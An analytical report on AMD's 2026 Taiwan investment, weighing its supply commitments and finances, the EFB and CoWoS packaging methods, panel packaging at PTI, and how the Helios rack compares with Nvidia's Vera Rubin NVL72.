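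The filing neither confirms nor refutes the $10 billion headline, because AMD reports its commitments by year and not by country or supplier. Readers can't distinguish a Taiwanese packaging contract from an American cloud contract. The accounts contain no $10 billion item, but AMD was not required to create one.

Whatever the $10 billion contains, it does not seem to mark a change of course in May, because AMD had begun a much larger expansion of its supply before Su flew to Taipei. AMD's commitments stood at $8.2 billion in March 2025, $9.4 billion in June and $12.1 billion in September, according to OpenCapital's *Balance Sheet Statement*, a page of data on the company. They more than doubled to $25.7 billion by March 2026, while AMD was preparing to produce Venice and the MI450 Series, then rose another 18% in the quarter of the announcement.

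### Is $10 billion a lot for AMD?

What the $10 billion consists of depends on what AMD counts as investment. The goods AMD sold in the first half of 2026 cost it $9.6 billion, excluding accounting charges for past acquisitions. At that rate, it would spend about $68 billion over three and a half years. If the $10 billion consists of orders for substrates, packaging and assembled racks, it would be 15% of that total, and AMD would be relabeling money it had to spend anyway. A commitment to buy would still help suppliers, who could borrow against it, but it would not change how AMD does business.

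The same sum would be very large if it were capital for factories. At its pace in the first half of 2026, AMD would need more than four years to spend $10 billion on property and equipment worldwide. To put that much into other companies' plants by 2029, it would have to roughly double its capital spending or pay out a similar amount in advances.

Su's argument that AMD should share its partners' costs at the start suggests the second meaning, as do the rises in prepayments and capital spending. But those amounts are far too small to account for $10 billion. Even if all of both in the first half of 2026 had gone to Taiwan, which is certainly untrue of the capital spending, the total would have been $2.2 billion. The $10 billion seems most likely to be a mixture, with purchase commitments making up the largest part and advances and equipment a smaller one.

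In the article that Webull republished, Manali Pradhan read the same filing as a sign that "fabless" no longer means "capital-light". Pradhan is right that AMD must now tie up large sums to secure its supply. But the $30.3 billion is a poor measure of capital, since most of it is due within months and some of it is for software. AMD's purchases of property and equipment were 5.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 3.3% a year earlier. That is still a modest share for a company whose products depend on some of the world's most expensive factories.

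AMD can afford the plan, but it has less financial room than its profits suggest. In the month of the announcement, it replaced a $3 billion credit line with one of $5 billion and raised the limit on its short-term borrowing in the money markets from $3 billion to $5.5 billion. It had drawn on neither by the end of June. In August it sold $4.75 billion of bonds for "general corporate purposes", according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That category is broad and could include spending on Taiwanese suppliers.

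Sci-Tech Today's *AMD Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) shows that AMD had $15.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Spread evenly, the $10 billion Taiwan plan would take about $714 million a quarter, and AMD's cash would cover more than five years of spending at that rate. But its operations brought in only $1.2 billion in the third quarter, about half as much as in the second, and $554 million remained after capital spending, Freedom Bunker reported. The main reason for the drop was that inventories rose by $3 billion in three months, to $11.5 billion, as AMD prepared for larger deliveries. The increase most likely came from goods arriving under those purchase commitments, and AMD has to pay for many of them before its customers pay for the finished racks.

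The AMD figure to compare with Nvidia's supply commitments is the $30.3 billion rather than the $10 billion, after subtracting whatever part is for cloud capacity and software. A company's commitments are everything it has promised to pay as of a single day, while the $10 billion is a plan for Taiwan over several years. Nvidia's much larger sales let it make larger commitments at less risk. In its June filing, AMD warned investors that some competitors have greater financial resources, and that Nvidia uses its resources to influence customers who do business with AMD.

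### The increase promised in October

Su returned to Taiwan in October and said on the 6th that the $10 billion investment was going completely according to plan and that "we will increase this number", according to a Chinese-language report from the Taiwanese news site UDN, *蘇姿丰：台灣對全球半導體「絕對關鍵」對AMD「非常非常關鍵」* (2026). She gave no new total. AMD had published no yearly schedule in May, so outsiders had nothing to check the progress against.

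She said companies used to arrange capacity a year or two ahead, but AMD was now discussing needs three to five years away with TSMC, its packaging partners and its substrate suppliers. AMD wanted new capacity for wafers, packaging and substrates to become available at the same time. She said AMD had increased its supply in 2026 but still fallen behind demand, and would increase it substantially in 2027.

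Longer planning could explain why AMD's commitments for 2027 and beyond had grown so quickly by June. It also makes a higher headline figure easy to reach if AMD counts purchase contracts as investment, because every new order for 2028 or 2029 can then add to the total without AMD putting more capital into a factory.

A much larger figure appeared the next day in the headline of MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). The article, by Jules Rimmer, mentions only the $10 billion, which Su had reaffirmed while in Taiwan. It also covers her meetings in South Korea, where she was trying to secure memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, so the headline probably refers to AMD's whole supply chain. AMD had already committed tens of billions across that supply chain by June, when its contracts for the second half of 2026 alone came to $17.4 billion.

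## Whether the packaging money helps accelerators or server CPUs

AMD's accounts show how much it has promised to pay suppliers, but not which chips the new packaging lines will handle. In the May announcement, AMD and its packaging partner PTI both tied EFB to the Venice server CPU, not to the MI450 Series, which uses TSMC's CoWoS-L method. Money spent on EFB can therefore only indirectly help the generation of accelerators AMD is now shipping.

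### How to join chips side by side

The simplest way to connect two chips in a package is to run wires through the substrate. These wires are thick, so few fit along the edge of a chip. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures*, by AMD packaging architect Dhavaleswarapu (2024), showed that AMD connected the chips in its fourth-generation EPYC CPUs this way, using special circuits to send many signals over a few fast wires.

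High-bandwidth memory needs far more wires than that. A stack of HBM4, the generation AMD uses in the MI450 Series, exchanges data over 2,048 connections (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). Each accelerator has 12 stacks, so it needs nearly 25,000 wires for memory data alone. Only silicon can easily carry wiring that fine, so designers put silicon between the chips and the substrate.

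The older approach is a full silicon interposer, a thin slab that contains wiring but does no computing. The processors and memory sit side by side on the slab, which sits on the substrate. TSMC calls its version CoWoS-S. The slab has to be large enough to hold all the chips, which limits the size of the package. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, can expose only about 860 square millimetres at a time, an area known as the reticle limit. To make a bigger interposer, the foundry must print several adjacent exposures and connect the wires where they meet.

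With CoWoS-L, TSMC replaces the large silicon interposer with small pieces of silicon called bridges and puts them only where two chips need dense wiring between them. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* explains that this keeps the wiring density of silicon without the drawbacks of a very large interposer. LaPedus's *ASE Rolls Out High-End Package For AI Apps* reports that TSMC introduced the method in 2022 and that Nvidia chose it for its Blackwell accelerators.

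EFB uses much the same idea. Its bridges sit inside a fan-out layer of copper wiring in an insulating material, which spreads the chips' contacts over a wider area. AMD's bridge lies on top of the substrate, whereas Intel's comparable method, EMIB, embeds the bridge in it, as Dick James of the analysis firm TechInsights pointed out when AMD first used EFB in 2021.

AMD has not published its manufacturing steps, but its partner ASE has described a technology closely related to EFB in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Opportunities And Challenges Of FOPLP Technology*. ASE first forms tall copper pillars on a temporary carrier and places the bridges among them. It fills the gaps with moulding compound, grinds the surface flat and adds layers of copper wiring. Then it attaches the processors and memory so that neighbouring chips sit over a shared bridge. Finally, it removes the carrier and adds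 solder bumps underneath to connect the assembly to the substrate. The bridges carry signals between neighbouring chips, and the pillars carry power and other signals up from below.

The bridges matter because copper wiring in a fan-out layer is much coarser than wiring on silicon. ASE's finest fan-out lines are 2 micrometres wide with gaps of the same size, which allows 250 wires per millimetre. On a bridge, lines and gaps are under half a micrometre, so more than 1,000 would fit. Dhavaleswarapu gave similar figures for AMD's designs: 220 to 250 wires per millimetre in each fan-out layer, and 500 to 1,000 on silicon, whether in a bridge or an interposer. Moving one bit took 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules with EFB and about 0.3 with an interposer. By AMD's figures, EFB roughly matches an interposer in wiring density and energy use.

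EFB's cost advantage is harder to measure because the companies do not publish prices. The Taipei Times reported that EFB is cheaper and takes less area than a conventional silicon interposer. *Powertech's PiFO Gambit* (Brown, 2026) put the manufacturing cost of PTI's version about 30% lower, apparently also compared with a silicon interposer. CoWoS-L already does without the full interposer, so AMD would probably save less by moving an accelerator from CoWoS-L to EFB.

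A cheaper packaging method can cost more overall if it has a lower yield, meaning that fewer of the finished packages work. Suppose an accelerator's chips and memory cost $10,000 and its packaging costs $1,000 (both figures are invented). A method that is 30% cheaper saves $300 per unit. But if it ruins three more packages in every hundred, it wastes about $300 worth of good chips and memory per unit made, which cancels the saving. A server CPU package contains no HBM, so each failure usually wastes less, which makes CPUs a sensible place for AMD to start using a new packaging method.

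### Round wafers and rectangular panels

Packaging companies normally build these layers on round wafers, which suit machines developed for making chips, but large rectangles leave much of a circle unused. In ASE's example, a wafer 300 millimetres across holds nine interposers of about 60 by 70 millimetres, while a square panel 300 millimetres on each side holds 16. The panel has 27% more area but holds 78% more interposers, because they cover about three quarters of the panel and about half of the wafer.

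PTI works with much larger panels of 510 by 515 millimetres. By its count, a panel yields about 45 large packages and a wafer yields eight or nine, according to wallstreet-online's *Anlagen für die AMD & Broadcom Lieferkette?*. The panel has 3.7 times the wafer's area but yields at least five times as many packages, so PTI gets a third to a half more packages per square millimetre. The advantage shrinks for small packages, which fill a round wafer fairly well.

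Panels are hard to produce because much of the established equipment relies on the wafer being round. To coat a wafer evenly, a machine drops liquid on the centre and spins the wafer. On a panel, ASE has to spread the liquid through a slit and adjust the materials, and still produce an even film. Alignment is also difficult, and a bridge that is slightly out of place can ruin the package. The copper contacts on a bridge may be just 20 micrometres across, and ASE has to open holes of 10 to 15 micrometres directly above them.

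Warping makes all of this worse. Silicon, copper and plastic expand by different amounts when heated, so the panel bends, and a larger panel can bend further. At a packaging conference in 2026, Ahmad and colleagues reported severe warping in a test piece only 240 millimetres square, which Intel had made with its own bridge method. ASE is starting with 310-millimetre panels and plans to move to 600-millimetre ones later.

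PTI has been more ambitious about size and has faced delays. Brown reported in April that the company had overcome warping and was aiming for yields of 95% to 98%. According to wallstreet-online, yields had passed 90% by August, but slow deliveries of specialised equipment had delayed the expansion and PTI still had qualification tests to complete. So although AMD said in May that PTI had "qualified" panel-based EFB, the process was not ready for mass production. PTI now expects mass production to begin around the middle of 2027, too late to contribute much to Venice's first year.

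### Which AMD chips use which method

AMD has used most of these methods at one time or another.

| Method | How neighbouring chips connect | AMD products |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary substrate | Coarse wires in the board underneath | Fourth-generation EPYC CPUs |
| Silicon interposer, such as CoWoS-S | One large piece of silicon | MI300 and MI350 accelerators |
| CoWoS-L | Silicon bridges, made by TSMC | MI450 Series; reportedly some Venice CPUs |
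| EFB on wafers | Silicon bridges in a fan-out layer | MI200 accelerators; Venice CPUs |
| EFB on panels | The same, on rectangular panels | None in volume yet; PTI's chairman named Venice |

There is good evidence of how the MI450 Series is packaged. ServeTheHome describes an MI455X as eight computing chips stacked on two larger base chips, with two more chips for outside connections. The computing chips use TSMC's 2-nanometre process and the others use a 3-nanometre one. CoWoS-L packaging joins the base chips to each other, to the connection chips and to the 12 stacks of memory. TrendForce's *AMD Unveils MI455X Targeting Nvidia Rubin; TSMC 2nm, CoWoS-L Demand Seen Rising* (2026) gives the same account, citing Tom's Hardware.

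EFB is suitable for accelerators in principle. AMD's MI200 series, launched in 2021, used it to connect two GPU chips with up to eight stacks of an earlier type of HBM. James inferred from AMD's patent that a packaging contractor rather than TSMC was doing the work, and noted that SPIL, now one of AMD's EFB partners, had a similar technique. AMD then switched to silicon interposers for the MI300. Since EFB and CoWoS-L both rely on bridges, AMD could plausibly use EFB again in a later accelerator, but it would have to design the package for EFB and test it thoroughly. It would have little reason to do so for the MI450 Series, which is already in production.

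Advanced packaging is newer to server CPUs than to accelerators. In AMD's May release, John Yu of SPIL said that methods such as EFB were extending advanced packaging "into new applications", which describes a server CPU much better than an accelerator. Venice also has more to gain from dense wiring than earlier EPYC processors. XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* reported that the largest version combines eight computing chips with two for memory and other connections. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Enterprise CPU and GPU roadmap* reported that AMD planned for it to move up to 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, up from 0.6 in the previous generation.

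This is consistent with Su's remarks in May that EFB was still early and was a way to lower costs alongside CoWoS. In October, Reuters asked her whether PTI's panels could be an alternative to TSMC's packaging. She did not answer directly, but praised TSMC and said "we do need more capacity overall", according to The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*.

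Some later evidence suggests PTI's panels could have a wider role. TrendForce's *Powertech Bets NT$70B on World’s First Panel-Level AI Chip Packaging in 2027* (2026) reported that customers including AMD and Broadcom had booked all of PTI's panel capacity for 2027. PTI plans to use the process for AI chips with HBM as well as for server CPUs. But Broadcom designs AI chips for large cloud companies, so the chips with HBM may well be Broadcom's. PTI's chairman has said AMD's project should enter volume production in mid-2027, but he is not reported to have named an accelerator. Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, suggested the project is for AMD's Zen 7 processors, which are CPUs.

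AMD has not said how many EFB packages it makes, but PTI's plans allow an estimate of how many could be made on panels. PTI expects to process about 2,000 panels a month by mid-2027, and each panel holds 45 to 90 packages, depending on their size. At that rate, it could make 540,000 to 1.08 million packages in the second half of 2027 for AMD, Broadcom and any other customers, before subtracting failures. At the 5,000 panels a month planned for 2028, it could make 2.7 million to 5.4 million a year. Until then, most EFB packages will have to come from ASE and SPIL, which build them on wafers.

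### Could Venice free CoWoS capacity for accelerators?

EFB can free CoWoS capacity for accelerators only if AMD uses it for CPUs that would otherwise have needed CoWoS. Earlier EPYC generations did not need it, because AMD wired their chips together through the substrate, so EFB frees no CoWoS capacity compared with them.

There is reasonable evidence, however, that CoWoS is a real alternative for Venice. Commercial Times reported in July that some high-end Venice models would use CoWoS-L. Morgan Stanley seems to have made the same assumption. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs With 6.75M Units*, quotes the bank's forecast that AMD may produce 6.75 million Venice CPUs in 2027, up from about 1.25 million in 2026. The bank based this forecast on the CoWoS capacity it expected customers to use, which would make little sense if Venice used none.

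If Morgan Stanley is right, Venice will use a lot of CoWoS capacity in 2027, and AMD could free some of it by moving more Venice models to EFB. PTI's panels could handle only a small share of that packaging in 2027. Even if all the output estimated above for the second half of the year went to AMD, it would cover at most 16% of 6.75 million CPUs. ASE and SPIL might package many more, but neither has published its EFB capacity.

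To turn freed packaging capacity into more accelerators, AMD would also need more memory and wafers. Each additional MI455X requires 12 stacks of HBM4, and memory is scarce. Its computing chips are made on the same kind of 2-nanometre wafers as AMD's Venice CPUs. If wafers are the tightest constraint, making more CPUs could leave AMD with fewer accelerators. Su's call in October for more wafer capacity makes this a practical concern.

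Part of the packaging money may help accelerators more directly. Commercial Times expected ASE to take on some of the CoWoS work of attaching chips to wafers, because CoWoS-L capacity was tight. AMD could therefore get more MI450s by paying for equipment at ASE, without using EFB. AMD has not said how it divides the money between CoWoS and EFB.

AMD may also gain an advantage over Nvidia's own server CPU, Vera. According to Mujtaba, Nvidia packages Vera with CoWoS-R, which uses an organic layer in place of silicon. Nvidia therefore depends on TSMC's packaging lines for both its CPUs and its accelerators. To the extent that AMD can make EFB work at ASE, SPIL and PTI, it can expand CPU production without more packaging from TSMC.

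### CPUs for Helios and for AI agents

Helios racks need too few Venice CPUs to explain a large investment in CPU packaging. Each rack has one CPU for every four accelerators, so a hypothetical one million accelerators would need 250,000 CPUs, less than 4% of Morgan Stanley's Venice forecast for 2027. AMD could set those aside even during a shortage, though this would disappoint some of its other customers. Venice also won't keep this role for long. XPU.pub reported that AMD plans to pair the accelerators in its next rack, Helios 500, with a CPU called Verano from the second half of 2027.

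AI agents could have a much larger effect. When someone asks a chatbot a question, an accelerator does most of the computing. An agent given a longer task might search a database, open web pages, write a program, run it and read the error messages before trying again. The model still runs on accelerators, but most of the other steps run on CPUs. A shortage of CPUs can leave expensive accelerators idle until those steps finish.

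Futurum Group's *AMD’s Venice Ramping on 2nm* argues that AI agents are returning the ratio towards one CPU per GPU, as Su also expects, after years of one CPU for every two or four GPUs. It says some agent work needs up to 64 logical CPU cores per GPU. A logical core is what software treats as one core, and a physical core can provide more than one.

Counting chips can exaggerate the change, though, because CPUs have been gaining cores. If AMD used the 256-core version of Venice, the 18 CPUs in a Helios rack would have 4,608 cores, or 64 for each of the 72 accelerators. Such a rack could already meet the higher requirement with one CPU for every four accelerators. Agents may still need many more CPUs in separate servers, especially if millions of people keep agents running all day.

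AMD is well placed to sell those CPUs. Its share of the server CPU market rose from under 1% in 2017 to nearly 29% in late 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for more than half, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD EPYC Venice 2026 with 1.3x Thread Density and 1.7x Performance*. XPU.pub considers Intel's current server processors outclassed. It considers Nvidia only a limited threat for now, partly because Vera cannot directly run the large amount of software written for Intel and AMD processors.

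Morgan Stanley's forecasts suggest Nvidia is a bigger threat to AMD. The bank expects 5.75 million Vera CPUs in 2027, only about 15% fewer than it expects for AMD's Venice. Many of those will presumably go into Nvidia's own racks, where AMD cannot compete for the CPU order. If AI agents increase the number of CPUs needed per accelerator, Nvidia can also sell more CPUs to its existing customers.

Forecasts for the whole market differ widely. In October, Citi estimated that annual CPU sales could grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion by 2030, or roughly 60% a year, according to Asianet Newsable. The bank reasoned that always-on personal agents, such as Meta's Muse, would need far more computing than chatbots do. It called AMD the main beneficiary and raised its share price target from $575 to $800.

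Citi's figure is higher than even Morgan Stanley's (2026) optimistic case for server CPUs, published in May, of $283 billion. Su's forecast is much lower, at just over $120 billion. If Citi's starting figure of $29 billion grew at the 35% a year she expects, it would reach about $130 billion, so the two forecasts seem to cover roughly the same market and differ in how fast they assume it will grow. Su has a strong incentive to be optimistic about CPUs and still forecasts less than Citi, so her figure seems the safer basis for judging the investment.

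Either forecast would justify building a lot of CPU packaging capacity, and the profits could help AMD pay for future accelerators. But they would not be enough to close the revenue gap with Nvidia. At the rate it reported in May, Nvidia was taking in about $326 billion a year, more than Citi expects all CPU makers combined to sell in 2030.

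## Whether AMD's complete racks can compete with Nvidia's

More packaging capacity can raise AMD's accelerator sales only if customers want the finished systems. The largest buyers now want whole racks, and Nvidia was selling those well before AMD launched its Helios rack in July 2026.

### Why customers buy racks instead of chips

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers it acquires in training. An accelerator works fastest when the parameters sit in its own high-bandwidth memory, but the biggest models do not fit in one accelerator's memory. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that chip companies use in benchmarks, has 671 billion parameters (*Posts by Neha Mathews*), which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's current accelerator, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least three. Users' conversations also take up memory, so a company that serves many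 people at once needs more accelerators.

The other reason to use many accelerators is speed. A training run that would take months on a few machines can finish in days or weeks on a large cluster, as Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* explains, provided the accelerators work together efficiently.

Suppose a company splits a language model across four accelerators. The model has a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by a large table. Each accelerator holds a quarter of each table and calculates a quarter of the answer. The next layer needs the whole answer, so all four accelerators have to exchange their quarters before any of them can continue. A model with 60 layers requires at least 60 of these exchanges for every token, the fragment of a word that the model produces at each step.

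If the calculation takes 10 microseconds per layer and the exchange takes 2 (both figures are invented), the accelerators spend a sixth of their time waiting. If the links were six times slower, the exchange would take 12 microseconds and the accelerators would wait more than half the time. Accelerators that calculate twice as fast would then cut the total time by less than a quarter.

Each accelerator in a Helios rack can send 1.8 terabytes a second to the others in the rack, roughly six times the maximum of 0.3 terabytes a second it can send to another rack. Engineers call the links inside a rack "scale-up" and the links between racks "scale-out". They try to keep the parts of a model that exchange data constantly inside one rack, and use the slower links for work that needs less communication, such as training copies of a model on different data and combining the results after each step.

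Many recent models make fast links even more valuable. A "mixture of experts" model contains many specialised sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This reduces computation, but the sub-networks a token needs may be on any of dozens of accelerators. For two generations, Nvidia's NVLink connections were the only way to get top performance from such models when they were spread across many accelerators, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. SemiAnalysis's *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) explains that AMD's accelerators from the MI300X to the MI355X had fast links only within groups of eight. An AMD rack could therefore perform worse than an Nvidia rack even if the individual chips were equally good.

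### What is in a Helios rack

A Helios rack has 18 compute trays. Each holds four MI455X accelerators, the main model in the MI450 Series, and one Venice CPU, which makes 72 accelerators and 18 CPUs. AMD's standard design uses a 96-core Venice that runs at up to 5 gigahertz, because fewer, faster cores keep the accelerators supplied with work better than many slower ones. That gives each accelerator 24 CPU cores. Customers can fit the 256-core version instead, and for AI agents that need still more cores, AMD has designed a separate rack called Helion with up to 128 CPUs, according to HotHardware's *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*.

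Each accelerator has 432 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 31 terabytes across the rack. An accelerator can read its memory at 23.3 terabytes a second, or all of it in about 19 milliseconds. Reading speed often limits how fast a model can answer, because the accelerator has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token.

Six more trays hold 12 network switches made by Broadcom. Every accelerator connects to all 12, so data crosses only one switch to reach any other accelerator in the rack. If one switch fails, each accelerator loses a twelfth of its bandwidth and the job continues. For traffic between racks, each accelerator can have up to three of AMD's own network cards. AMD got that technology when it bought the networking company Pensando in 2022.

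The Helios cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a format from Meta that any manufacturer can use. It is 1.2 metres wide, about double the width of Nvidia's racks, and 1.3 metres deep. StorageReview puts the power draw at 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload. Pumps push about 385 litres of coolant through the rack every minute. Each tray weighs about 77 kilograms. A company with a data centre designed for standard racks may have to change the floor plan, the pipes and the way staff handle equipment to install Helios.

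Nvidia's competing rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 accelerators. The figures below come mainly from StorageReview. The totals for peak compute are StorageReview's figure for one accelerator multiplied by 72.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 18 Venice | 36 Vera |
| Memory per accelerator | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory per rack | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
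| Memory bandwidth per accelerator | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 1.7 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s |
| Peak 4-bit calculation per rack | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| Peak 8-bit calculation per rack | 1.4 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops |
| Links inside the rack, per accelerator | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Links between racks, per accelerator | up to 2,400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
| Link to the CPU | 256 GB/s per accelerator | 1.8 TB/s for two accelerators |
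| Switches | 12, from Broadcom | 36, Nvidia's own |
| Cabinet | Double width | Single width |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The figures for links inside the rack and to the CPU add up both directions.

On paper, Helios matches or beats Nvidia's rack on most of the specifications that affect speed. The clearest exception is the link between the accelerators and the CPU, which is far faster in Nvidia's rack. This helps when a model or its users' conversations overflow into the CPU's memory. But AMD attaches its network cards directly to the accelerators, while traffic between Nvidia's racks has to pass through the CPU.

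Some of AMD's advantages will be smaller in the racks customers install. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to choose two network cards per accelerator instead of three, which would bring AMD down to Nvidia's 1,600 gigabits a second. In November AMD announced a version of the accelerator with 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as Rubin, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти*. (AMD calls this version the MI450X, reusing the name from its May release.) Shan and colleagues also report that most of Meta's orders are for a custom model with half the computing chips and half the memory stacks. They consider this custom model a poor choice for large language models and expect Meta's own AI researchers to prefer Rubin.

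AMD also uses more silicon to get its lead. The MI455X contains 3,470 square millimetres of processing silicon, which Shan and colleagues call by far the most in any package now shipping, and its computing chips use a newer manufacturing process than Rubin's. They consider a lead of about 15% in peak computing performance modest for that much extra silicon, and attribute the small gain to a less efficient design. This could make AMD's accelerators more expensive to produce, and it means AMD needs more from its foundry and packaging suppliers to deliver the same amount of computing.

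### Peak speeds and test results

A chip's peak figure assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy, which never happens in practice. At the July launch, AMD said it had measured 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations a second) of 4-bit calculation on one MI455X, half the advertised peak of 40, even with the matrix shape most favourable to the chip. StorageReview praised AMD for disclosing a number that most companies would hide. Memory and links came much closer to their ratings. Memory reached 20 of 23.3 terabytes a second, and the links reached 3.2 of 3.6.

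The gap makes AMD's 15% lead in peak speed nearly meaningless. Rubin's peak is 35 petaflops, so if Nvidia's software could keep it 60% busy, it would deliver 21 petaflops and beat the MI455X. The two companies' peak figures also use slightly different four-bit number formats. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the hardware stores a shared scaling factor for each small group of numbers. Nvidia's format uses smaller groups and finer scaling, which takes more work but preserves more accuracy. Shan and colleagues found in AMD's published code that the MI455X can also use Nvidia's format, which should make fair comparisons easier.

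AMD (2026) claimed at the launch that Helios would produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin NVL72. According to the footnotes, AMD compared an estimate of its own rack's output with Nvidia's published figures and used projected rental prices for both. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) has a favourable title, but the advantages it lists are also AMD's claims.

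The best-known independent tests are the MLPerf benchmarks, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own machines, but under common rules, and other participants review the results. MLCommons published two relevant rounds in the second half of 2026, and neither included Helios.

The first, in September, tested inference, which means running a trained model. Nvidia entered Vera Rubin for the first time and got up to 3.7 times the throughput of its previous rack, the GB300 NVL72, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. AMD's results came from the MI355X and two related accelerators, which all predate the MI450 Series. Schilling (2026) reported in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that AMD's chips ran in a group of 512, so its older hardware can at least work at that scale.

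The November round tested training. Koparkar (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast per accelerator as the GB300. Going from 256 Rubins to 1,024 cut the time to train a version of DeepSeek from 16 minutes to about four, so almost none of the added capacity was wasted. The largest entry with AMD hardware had 128 accelerators. Hardwareluxx attributed this to the limits of AMD's current generation, which lacks links like those in Helios.

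In November, AMD reported that Helios had run DeepSeek-R1 in the company's laboratory at 21,333 tokens a second per accelerator, up to 30% more than Nvidia had achieved in September, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. This is much better evidence than the July estimates because AMD ran a real model on a real rack. But nobody outside AMD reviewed the test. AMD also chose the version in which all requests are available at the start, which measures total output, not how quickly a user would get an answer.

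AMD also had about a month longer than Nvidia to tune its software. Nvidia says software improvements alone raised its results by up to 1.6 times between the April and September rounds, so Nvidia could plausibly make up a 30% deficit in a few months. ServerNews reported that AMD attributed its result partly to having 20% more memory bandwidth than Vera Rubin. In July, AMD put that advantage at 6%, and it is unclear why the figure changed.

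Helios is probably in the same class as Vera Rubin when it works properly. It will remain uncertain whether it is faster, or responds as quickly when thousands of people use it at once, until AMD or a customer submits it for an independent test.

### How many accelerators a gigawatt supports

AMD's largest customers order in gigawatts. At 225 to 245 kilowatts per rack, one gigawatt could run about 4,080 to 4,440 Helios racks. With 72 accelerators per rack, that is between 294,000 and 320,000 accelerators, along with 73,000 to 80,000 Venice CPUs.

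Those are upper limits, because a data centre also has to power its pumps, storage and the network between racks. Assuming that equipment takes a sixth of the electricity, a gigawatt would support about 3,400 to 3,700 racks and 245,000 to 267,000 accelerators. On the same assumption, OpenAI's agreed 6 gigawatts would support around 300,000 fewer accelerators if the contract counts the power of the whole site rather than only the computers. Later generations will use different amounts of power, and Meta's custom accelerators probably do already.

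Nvidia's racks seem to need about as much electricity per accelerator as AMD's Helios racks. In a preliminary result from another MLCommons test, 32 Rubin accelerators and their supporting equipment drew 100.89 kilowatts, Koparkar reports. That is 3.2 kilowatts per accelerator, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 for Helios, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment.

A customer with a fixed supply of electricity could therefore install a similar number of either company's accelerators, and would earn more from whichever produced more tokens per watt. In the same test, Vera Rubin produced about 410 tokens a second per kilowatt while running an AI agent, compared with 37 for Nvidia's previous rack at a similar response speed. AMD has to compete with Nvidia's rate of improvement as well as its current rack.

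### ZT Systems and the companies that build Helios

AMD knew how to design processors, but a rack also needs power supplies, cooling, cabling and a frame, and they all have to work together. AMD got most of its expertise in designing racks from ZT Systems, the server builder it bought in March 2025.

AMD paid $4.4 billion for ZT: $3.2 billion in cash, $860 million in AMD shares and $361 million that depended on conditions ZT later met. AMD did not intend to keep most of what it bought, which included $1.5 billion in cash and a manufacturing business worth about $2.5 billion after its debts. It recorded only $426 million of the price as goodwill, which it attributes mainly to ZT's workforce. That figure is a rough accounting value for the engineers, and it suggests that AMD paid much less than $4.4 billion for the skill it wanted.

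AMD sold the factories to Sanmina in October 2025 for $2.4 billion in cash, before adjustments, plus shares. It can receive up to $450 million more by 2028 if certain conditions are met. The two companies also signed a manufacturing agreement with an initial term of five years, so AMD can keep using the factories. AMD had good reason to sell, because Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec would have been less willing to build Helios for a company that competed with them in server manufacturing.

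In AMD's *2025 Annual Report*, Su wrote that the ZT purchase sped up Helios's development. The claim is hard to check, but AMD had never sold a system like Helios, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) also lists ZT's engineering among its main ingredients.

AMD's website describes its Helios rack as "a reference design, not a product for sale", meaning a tested plan that other companies build from. According to AMD's brochure, server makers can develop their own versions, large cloud companies can adapt the design to their data centres, and other customers can buy a rack from one of AMD's partners. AMD therefore depends on the server builders named in May to make the trays, and each gigawatt of Helios needs more than 73,000 compute trays and 24,000 switch trays.

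An open design lets customers change suppliers or components and spares AMD the cost of running factories, but it also gives AMD less control. Nvidia designs its own switches to suit a rack of 72 accelerators. AMD buys its switches from Broadcom, the only company shipping a suitable model, and uses only 432 of the 512 connections on each. When something fails, engineers from several companies may have to work out whose part is at fault.

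Shan and colleagues found more serious problems in how Helios is put together. Electrical signals weaken as they travel through copper, and those in Helios are too weak by the time they reach the switches. Up to 85% of the links therefore need a retimer, a small chip that cleans up the signal and sends it on. This adds more than 550 Broadcom chips per rack, which Nvidia's rack doesn't need. The retimers all use power and have to be adjusted before the rack works.

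The trays are also full of loose cables that workers have to fit by hand. Nvidia had the same trouble with its previous racks and removed the cables from the trays in Vera Rubin, but by the time it announced the change, AMD was too far along to copy it. In July, Shan and colleagues said production was slow for these reasons.

The Taiwan investment could help, because rack manufacturing is one of its three stated purposes. More assembly lines, test equipment and trained staff would let AMD's partners build a difficult rack faster, but making the rack easier to build will take a new design.

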